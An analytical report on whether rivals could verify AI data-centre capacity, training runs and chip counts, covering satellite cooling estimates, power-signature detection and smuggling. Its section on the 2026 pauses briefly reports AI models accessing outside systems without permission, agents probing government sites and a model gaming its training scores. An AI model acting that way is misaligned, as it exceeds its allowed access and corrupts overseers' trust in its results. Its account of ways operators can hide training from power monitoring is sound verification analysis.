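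SatVu has published a thermal image from its earlier satellite, HotSat-1, in which some rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are warm while other parts of the site are dormant. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company advertises that investors could learn, days or weeks before the owner announces it, that a site is running. It also promises monitoring in any weather, which overstates what the satellite can do, because cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

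SatVu called the site in the picture a data centre. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* and the trade publication Payload identify it as a cryptocurrency mine, which Payload places in Rockdale, Texas. Like an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine is full of hot computers, but they do not train AI models.

Ordinary satellite images sometimes show that a site is running, even without a thermal camera. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image while a still one does not. On a cool day, water vapour may be visible above a working cooling tower. Both clues depend on the satellite passing at the right time.

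### From fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's computing capacity from pictures of its cooling equipment. As an intermediate step, it estimates IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead.

1. **Identify and count the cooling units.** The analyst notes the type of equipment, the number of units and the number and diameter of the fans. A wrong identification can ruin everything that follows. Epoch AI first took the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers.
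2. **Estimate the cooling capacity.** A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the size and fans of a unit into the heat it can remove. The specifications suggest that the true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, its estimates were almost exact.
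3. **Convert to IT power.** The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so the analyst divides by an overhead factor. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, such as one from a known number of chips, its results fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. It reckons that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.
4. **Work out facility power, if needed.** This is what the whole site draws at its peak. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence. Picking the wrong one of these would shift the result by about a sixth.
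5. **Infer the chips.** Pictures no longer help here. Epoch AI works out which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
6. **Convert to H100-equivalents.** The analyst multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides by the speed of an H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI uses for the comparison.

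The fifth step can change the answer more than any error in measuring fans. A hall with 100 MW of IT power can hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each, because each one needs 1,740 watts in all under Epoch AI's usual allowance for chips not made by Nvidia. The hall has about 144,000 H100-equivalents if each chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, but only about 44,000 if each does 0.76 times the work, and it looks the same from above in both cases.

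The agreement in the third step partly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference figures after finding larger errors at first. The best independent check is on the second step. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow through them, which corresponds to a capacity of just under 212 MW.

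Even a correct cooling capacity is not enough to work out the IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building there at 79 MW. Dividing 210.5 MW by any overhead between 1 and 1.2 would give at least 175 MW, more than double the listed figure. Spare towers for repairs and hot days may explain part of the gap, but an outsider cannot tell from a picture which towers are spare.

Where possible, Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of each building's facility power, based on direct reports of power capacity and its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. American air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the backup generators and the power of each. However, the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than they would need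 to run at full power, and a rival state could choose not to publish permits.

### Horinger and Omaha

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, Cottier and Bye saw few cooling towers, and one roof had no cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. They therefore concluded that the north zone buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out.

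That left four buildings with dense cooling, which the model estimated at 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces this to 216 MW because, by one report, only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone are in use. Three of the four buildings, with 170 MW between them, were running by August 2026. Images showed coloured ghosting on the fans of all three, and one also showed vapour above the first. For the fourth, the analysts relied on a local government notice of completion in September and allowed three more months to install the servers.

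Cottier and Bye converted 170 MW into a number of chips using estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumed four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, which brings the site to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, so the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

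This estimate is precise enough for their main conclusion. They credit SpaceX's Colossus 2 with about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger. Even if Horinger held 141,000 H100-equivalents, it would have only about an eighth of the capacity they give the American site. They also reviewed several other leading Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the estimate could not settle whether Horinger holds 60,000 H100-equivalents or 120,000.

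Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger. With the same mix of chips as Omaha, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 143,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Epoch AI inferred the chips at both sites from what each company had available at the time, so the difference is also an inference.

Omaha's buildings differ even more from one another. Epoch AI lists each at 79 MW, but it lists the first, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which it expected to open in June 2026, at 111,000. It projects about 400,000 for a fifth building in 2028. An analyst who assumed that the fifth building had the same computing capacity as the first because it had the same power would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

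The analyst also cannot assume that newer buildings provide more computing power per megawatt. Horinger's next building, which Epoch AI expects in early 2028, would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt, because of the Huawei chips planned for it. The ratio can differ even between two sites that use mostly the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents from 221 MW at another site in Inner Mongolia, or about 560 per megawatt, also with Huawei's 910C.

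### The case against satellite pictures

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking its spread. According to the Federation, they thought the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption were difficult to determine from an image.

The Federation accepts that satellites cannot see chips through a roof, but says their pictures can still verify visible equipment and construction progress, and support a broad estimate of capacity. Epoch AI's work suggests that other records can supply what the pictures lack. Sales figures are a clue to the type of chip, and permits and company statements help in estimating the power.

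Heim and Pilz are right about the chips, and the Horinger study supports them, because its chip figures came from sales estimates. A government that kept its chip purchases secret would weaken that part of the method without changing any buildings. The replies are stronger on power. Analysts can usually estimate the most power a site can use, but a still picture doesn't show how fast the fans are turning or how much power the site is using at that moment.

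*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises a further doubt, that satellites are unlikely to tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and favours tracking the chips themselves. The north zone at Horinger suggests that this is too pessimistic for ordinary data centres, since sparse cooling can rule a building out. Dense cooling is weaker evidence that a building does contain AI chips, because the building could be a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have counted 137 such mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. *Mechanisms* does see some use for infrared, because a steady temperature may show that a site is operating.

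### Which notifications could a rival confirm?

A notice that a company is building at a named place is the easiest kind to check. Free pictures would show the land being cleared within weeks, and better ones would later show whether the building had the cooling and power equipment of a data centre. Pictures would also expose an impossible schedule. If a government announced a 1-gigawatt site for June and the land was still bare in January, its rival would have good reason to doubt the date. Companies already make claims that pictures contradict. For example, pictures contradicted what the builder of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates said about its steel frame.

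Outsiders can check a site's size within limits. If a government announced a site with 200 MW of IT power, an outside estimate with an error of a factor of 1.4 would usually fall between about 140 and 280 MW. The receiver could be fairly confident that the site was not 500 MW, but could not rule out 250 MW.

A notice that gave the type and number of chips would be much easier to test than one that gave only H100-equivalents, because the receiver could work out how much power the chips needed and compare it with the site's cooling capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,500 watts of IT power per chip at Horinger. If Beijing announced 400,000 such chips there, they would need 600 MW, about twice what the four buildings can cool. If it announced 50,000, the receiver could not disprove the claim from the pictures, since the remaining cooling might be spare. Exaggeration is therefore easier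 to detect from cooling equipment than understatement is.

Outsiders can usually confirm when a site was ready only to within a few months. Epoch AI dates the second building at Omaha to November 2024, but it did not note that construction had ended until March 2025, and did not say it was confident until April. At Horinger, it saw that the first building was structurally complete in February 2025 and that its fans were turning in June, so the building could have started operating at any time in between. More frequent images, or thermal satellite images taken on a clear night, would narrow the range of possible dates.

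An outsider may not be able to tell which developer is using a data centre. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the parties often keep secret who is using which site. If a notice listed one company as planning to train a model in another's building, a rival could confirm that the building existed but would need other evidence to identify the tenant.

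## Can outsiders tell when a training run starts or stops?

Second-to-second changes in a data centre's power draw are a clue to whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Cooling equipment and turning fans cannot show which of the two is happening.

### Why training makes the power draw swing

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. They repeat the same short cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times.

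1. Every chip works through its own share of a small batch of data and calculates how the model should change. It draws close to its maximum power.
2. The chips send one another their results and combine them. Their processors have little to do in the meantime, so each chip draws much less power, sometimes almost as little as when it is idle.
3. Every chip applies the combined result, and the next iteration begins.

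During training, no chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so power draw dips across the whole site at the same moment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 chips at Microsoft's scale. Most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Power also dips, less often, when the system stops to save a copy of the model.

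The swings can be very large. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers an H100 that draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. Power supply losses raise the difference to 667 watts at the grid, so 100,000 chips running in step would swing by about 67 MW. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every chip drops to idle. If power fell by only 30%, the same chips would swing by a little over 20 MW, still a lot for a utility to absorb every second or so.

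During inference, the work of serving users, total power draw rises and falls with demand. Requests arrive at all times, and the servers constantly add new ones to the batch and drop finished ones, so nothing makes thousands of chips pause together. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) confirms that inference does not produce the repeated swings that training does.

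### Recognising training from a power reading

A utility can detect the rhythm of a data centre's computing work without entering the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a power company in Virginia. Dominion found a cycle that repeated about every two and a half seconds and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem, but it came from the work computers were doing. The finding did not identify a developer or the dates of a particular run.

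Two experiments in 2026 tried to recognise training automatically. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. The most recognisable moment was the update at the end of an iteration, when the chip is relatively quiet.

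This is strong evidence that training has a distinctive signature, but only someone with access to the server can attach the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp also counted light adjustments to an existing model as training. Large companies make such adjustments all the time, and governments would not normally give notice of them.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on the supply to a whole site would be enough to detect training. They had no readings from a real site, so they simulated a site. Their software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, looks for a frequency that stands out in each, and follows that frequency as it drifts. An overheated chip or a congested cable can slow every training iteration for hours, which shifts the frequency and causes simpler tests that look for a fixed frequency to fail.

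When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide, the software detected at least 96% of training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods when no training was running. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a whole day, which cut false alarms to about one in a thousand days.

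They also tried eight ways to hide a run. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each iteration so wildly that no steady rhythm remained. At its most effective, this hid the run in 73% of five-minute periods, but the software still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a test on a very small language model, training this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result. A developer racing a rival would therefore need nearly twice the computation for a 13% chance of going undetected through the first day, though the penalty for a frontier model could be quite different.

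A positive result would still need interpretation, because the software detects regular cycles, and work other than training can produce them. For example, an operator that runs a finished model over a huge fixed collection of documents may make its chips work in step. A chip's own power controls can also cycle. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single chip where they did so between 0.31 and 0.45 times a second, a range that includes Dominion's cycle. These small cycles should largely cancel out across thousands of chips, whereas the swings of a training run add up.

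### Who could take the measurements

A data centre's operator has by far the best data, because it knows which jobs are running on which chips and can read each chip's power, temperature and speed. But the operator is the party a rival wants to check. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software the operator controls reports these readings, so that software could replay readings recorded during innocent work while a hidden job ran.

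A utility is more independent, and it may already own suitable instruments. Some grid recorders take 30 or 60 readings a second, while Kimpson and colleagues require only two. Utilities' routine scheduling figures each cover 5 to 15 minutes, which would erase the rhythm but might show a large new load arriving.

However, utilities cannot always explain what they measure. Cheerla describes an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours in an area full of data centres. The owner of a facility, not the utility, confirmed that the facility's backup power units were responsible. A sudden fall in demand is just as ambiguous. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing about 3,800 MW switched to backup power after a single fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States. Anyone who saw only the fall might have thought that several companies had stopped work at once,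 but many of the computers were probably still running on batteries and generators.

According to NVIDIA, sudden changes in a data centre's power use may also cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the same grid. In principle, a foreign government could look for these by plugging a sensitive recorder into a socket in a nearby consulate. Such recorders can already detect the loss of a big load somewhere on a network. Picking out one training run among factories, trains and other data centres is much harder, and the grid measurements that Cheerla reviews do not show that it can be done.

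Satellites are the tool that rivals can use most freely, but they are the least suited to this task. A satellite photographs a site only as it passes over, so it can't track training iterations that last about a second each. The heat from each iteration also passes through water, pipes and fans before it reaches the roof, which blurs thousands of iterations together. Thermal images could show that a hall has gone from cold to hot, and so approximately date the start of its first job. But if the operator then switched the same chips from serving customers to training, the roof would be hot both before and after the switch.

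If a government announced that a training run would start on 1 March at a named site, its own power utility might be able to confirm the start time to the minute, but a rival that relied on satellites could confirm only that a suitable site was running.

### Batteries, mixed work and several sites

Data-centre operators have good reason to remove the swings even if they have nothing to hide, because repeated swings at the wrong frequency can damage turbine shafts in power stations or make long transmission lines oscillate. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. The main component of the 67 MW swing described above would be about 25 MW, so such a run would break the limit unless the operator smoothed its power draw.

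Operators can smooth the load by giving the chips pointless arithmetic whenever they would otherwise wait. Choukse and colleagues built a program that does this and slows training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program on a very large training cluster removed the pulses completely. NVIDIA has built related controls into its GB200 systems, including one that sets a minimum power draw.

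Batteries can have the same effect while wasting less energy. A battery charges while the chips exchange results and discharges while they calculate, so a meter outside the building records a constant power draw. Kimpson and colleagues accept that this would defeat their method and suggest putting the meter between the battery and the chips. An inspector allowed inside could do that, but a utility or a foreign government could not.

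Rivals therefore can't infer much from the absence of a rhythm when operators use smoothing. If a rival found no rhythm at an announced site, nobody might be training there, or the operator could be smoothing the load to protect the grid. A ban on deliberate concealment like the one in the 1972 missile treaty would not obviously help, since the operator could truthfully say that the utility required the smoothing equipment.

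In the simulation, the software detected every training run, even when training was mixed with other work and made up only a fifth of the computing load. It is harder to tell which run the software has found. If a company always has several small jobs under way, the start of a large one adds a rhythm to a site that already has some. Kimpson and colleagues note that the method does not measure the size of a run, which would determine whether a government had to announce it.

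Splitting a run between sites would reduce the swing in power draw at each. If a developer spread 100,000 H100s over four sites, each site's draw would swing by at most about 17 MW. But if the sites worked in step, all four swings would have the same rhythm, and a utility that served them all could notice the match. A developer could avoid this by letting the sites work independently and combine their results less often. Choukse and colleagues mention that this kind of training can make the model less accurate, and Kimpson and colleagues leave it out of their test.

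### How long is there to look?

The longer a run lasts, the more chances an outsider has to notice it. Suppose each H100-equivalent chip averages 40% of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the length of the run.

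| H100-equivalents in use | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 145 days |
| 81,000 (the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site) | 36 days | 18 days |
| 1.4 million | 2 days | 1 day |

The times would fall by up to half if the developer used 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast. They would be longer if the developer used only part of a site. With a tenth of the 1.4 million, the larger run would take three weeks.

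A run of 290 days gives rivals plenty of time to order satellite pictures, compare permits and ask questions. The evidence on when Horinger's first building started operating has a four-month gap, long enough to fit a 36-day run three times. A two-day run could begin and end between one clear satellite picture and the next. Even a notice sent 24 hours ahead, as is done for missile launches, would give a rival very little time to prepare.

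Many important runs may be smaller still. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

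This creates a problem for any agreement that requires notice of runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Belfield described as an emerging standard. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's new models in 2026 would have fallen below it, so a government could have left those models unannounced without breaking the agreement. Lowering the threshold would cover more runs, including shorter ones that are harder to detect.

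Kaplan also warns against inferring from a data centre's buildings what models its owner has trained. A site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents could do more than 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, over forty times the threshold. That figure is the most the owner could have used on one model. The owner may have used most of the capacity for customers, experiments and smaller models, and a picture of the roof cannot show how the capacity was divided.

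### The pauses of 2026

In theory, stopping a run should be as visible as starting one. The summer of 2026 provided a test, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had paused some training after their models accessed outside computer systems without permission.

Most of the training they paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts involves much the same kind of computation as serving users, so reinforcement learning probably has a less regular power signature than ordinary training. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested this.

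OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on "our latest models intended for deployment". The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI had also suspended some other uses of its models in research, and many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model with strong hacking abilities, had not yet resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) added that other research and work on customer products had continued.

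Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced a narrower measure. The company had paused "higher-risk RL environments" on unreleased models for several weeks. An environment here is a set of practice tasks with a way to score them, so Anthropic had withdrawn some tasks rather than stopped all training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement.

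Published accounts could easily mislead readers about the scope of Anthropic's pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models", without mentioning that the pause was limited to higher-risk environments. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had instituted a formal pause. Both descriptions are defensible, but a foreign ministry that read only one of them would have misjudged what had happened.

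OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company had halted training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This pause sounds broader than the one announced in August, and OpenAI gave a condition for restarting instead of a date.

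An outsider could have confirmed almost none of this. In their August statements, neither company named a data centre, gave the dates of its pause or said how many chips it affected. In news reports, Condon dated OpenAI's first pause to July and Nolan dated it to August. Someone who searched American grid records for a sudden drop in July would have found a 3,800 MW drop caused by the fault on the transmission line.

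Even with an address and dates, a rival might have seen no change. OpenAI continued other training and kept serving customers, and it could have used the chips freed by the pause for that work. The site would then have used as much power as before. The largest planned run was even harder to check because it had not begun, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding back a run or never planned one.

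A government that wanted to announce stops and restarts would have to decide which interruptions count. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its scores, and resumed from an earlier copy. The chips had worked normally throughout those three days. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, which may not have stopped any training.

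Outsiders got some confirmation from people with inside knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. The official could confirm that the administration had received the message, but the report does not describe any check on the training itself. The message also concerned a release, which outsiders can observe when it happens.

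Start dates can take months to emerge. On 8 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a timeline in which OpenAI revealed that a run for an experimental model had begun on 7 May. He had to work out whether "run" meant a training run or only an evaluation. Two governments would need to define the term before exchanging notices in different languages, since it can confuse even an experienced reader of a detailed public account.

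Being able to see a pause matters a great deal politically. On 8 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled one out "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Center for American Progress. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument about the Americans. Anthropic wrote that any industry-wide slowdown should be "legible and verifiable", but no one outside the company and its partners could see or verify its own pause.

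A company could make a pause in training visible by switching off every computer in a named data hall. The roof would cool, and a thermal satellite could photograph the change on the next clear night. But billions of dollars' worth of chips would sit idle while customers waited to use them, and the company could still continue the same training in a hall rented elsewhere.

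## Can a rival count the chips?

The chips in any data center a company rents come from a handful of factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory in a single unit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips use, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

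Anyone who has a model's file can copy it, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. Someone who could watch the known factories would therefore see nearly all the output. A rival government usually has no inspectors there, so it has to estimate output from company accounts, component supplies and trade records.

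### From revenue to chips

The simplest way to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia has sold is to take the data-centre revenue it reports every quarter and divide the part that comes from AI chips by their average price. Prices are partly secret, but this has a limited effect on the estimate. Epoch AI cites a report that the largest customers pay 5 to 10% less than others, and calculates that they therefore get only 3 to 6% more chips for their money than the average price implies.

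Dividing the chips among owners is harder. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers accounted for just over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but did not give a figure for each one. Epoch AI splits the total using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each customer spends on buildings and equipment. This comparison led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to about 13%. Had the share stayed at 11%, the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom.

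CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, offers a rare check on this kind of work. It disclosed that it had 250,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia sells, at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, from which Epoch AI inferred a fleet of 497,000. At typical rental prices, CoreWeave's chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported. The match is encouraging, although Epoch AI had to assume both the prices and how much of the time customers used the chips.

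Estimates based on component supplies depend less on the chip designer's accounts. Each chip needs a set amount of silicon, packaging capacity and HBM, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips a company can make. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers all three for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The main uncertainties are how many parts are faulty and how many a company has stockpiled.

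Customs data can show where chips go next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how to use trade statistics to identify countries through which buyers evade export controls. But the customs categories are broad. The heading for integrated circuits includes cheap ones, and a chip that crosses a border inside a server is usually classified under computers. A sudden jump in a small country's imports is a good reason to investigate but doesn't identify the final buyer.

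Nvidia often sells chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, and it records the revenue when it delivers the chips. The final customer may not switch them on until weeks or months later. Nvidia also held $21 billion of unsold or undelivered stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI leaves out of its count.

### Who owns the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. These counts must be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's slow H20 alone.

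Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 70% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, mainly chips of its own design.

This still appears to be the latest public count by owner, but it runs only to about the end of 2025 and has quickly become outdated. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the count's total.

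Accounting errors can also exceed the computing capacity of a data centre. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was about twelve times Epoch's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site.

Analysts can correctly identify which company bought a chip and still assign it to the wrong country. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. An analyst who sorted buyers by address would have counted their chips as American.

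### How many chips does China make?

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, so the method that works for Nvidia is less useful here. Epoch AI instead asked how much memory Huawei could get for its Ascend chips in 2026. It arrived at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents:

- 750,000 chips that use a simpler memory, probably made in China;
- 430,000 that use leftover Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025;
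- 240,000 that use new Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 that use other smuggled HBM.

The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 matches a press report of Huawei's own plans, so both totals may depend on what Huawei has told people. But a broad comparison with Nvidia doesn't need precise counts, because even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

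ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* covers more Chinese companies and estimates that domestic designers have supplied 904,000 H100-equivalents in total. About 700,000 of those are Huawei's, but ChinaTalk took that figure from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent estimate. The other 200,000 or so come from ChinaTalk's own tally of nine smaller designers. An error in the Huawei sales figure would also affect the estimate for Horinger.

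ChinaTalk then added the chips that Chinese companies have obtained in other ways.

| Source of China's computing | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
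| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the demand side, estimating how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He also got roughly 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared notes only after finishing. This is the most independent check available, but it tests only the total, where errors in the separate rows could cancel out. ChinaTalk would be "shocked" if the figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

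The ranges also show that smuggled chips are much harder to count than legal purchases. The top of the range is seven times the bottom for smuggled chips, but less than one and a half times the bottom for legal purchases.

### Smuggled and missing chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so some Chinese buyers get them through intermediaries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

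Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on evidence of exports and the other on sales in China. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful cases and scaled up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. The scaling is close to guesswork, since Epoch AI thinks the authorities and journalists may have caught anything from 10 to 80% of the trade. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

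New cases can change these estimates substantially. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling has little effect on the estimated world total, because Nvidia's revenue includes smuggled chips whoever ends up owning them, but it distorts the breakdown by owner. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's largest customers did not pass chips on to smugglers, so most smuggled chips presumably belong among the 3.36 million with small or unknown owners. If the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is right, nearly half of that group is in China.

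Checking a single suspicious buyer can take years. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. A foreign government would not normally have the Nvidia inventory that reveals this gap. American investigators opened a case in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site. Nvidia says that it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found $787 million of later imports, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The United States blacklisted the company in November 2026.

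That month, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* valued the Nvidia chips involved at no less than $7.5 billion. Alice Huang is a former Megaspeed executive. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) gives a total of 240,000 chips, or a plausible $31,000 each. But that total includes chips that Chinese companies only rented in data centres outside China, and the article could not establish how many had physically entered the country. Adding all 240,000 to an estimate of smuggling would therefore be a mistake.

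Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals worth about $13.3 billion but could not tell which deals Megaspeed had fulfilled or who had used the computers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The sum includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex went on the blacklist with Megaspeed, denies diverting any restricted chips and calls the listing "erroneous" (Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

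### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it never imports. According to one entry in Megaspeed's records, Apex paid a refundable deposit of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under a contract that lets the customer use machines in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk calls this kind of access "the mother of all uncertainties". It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

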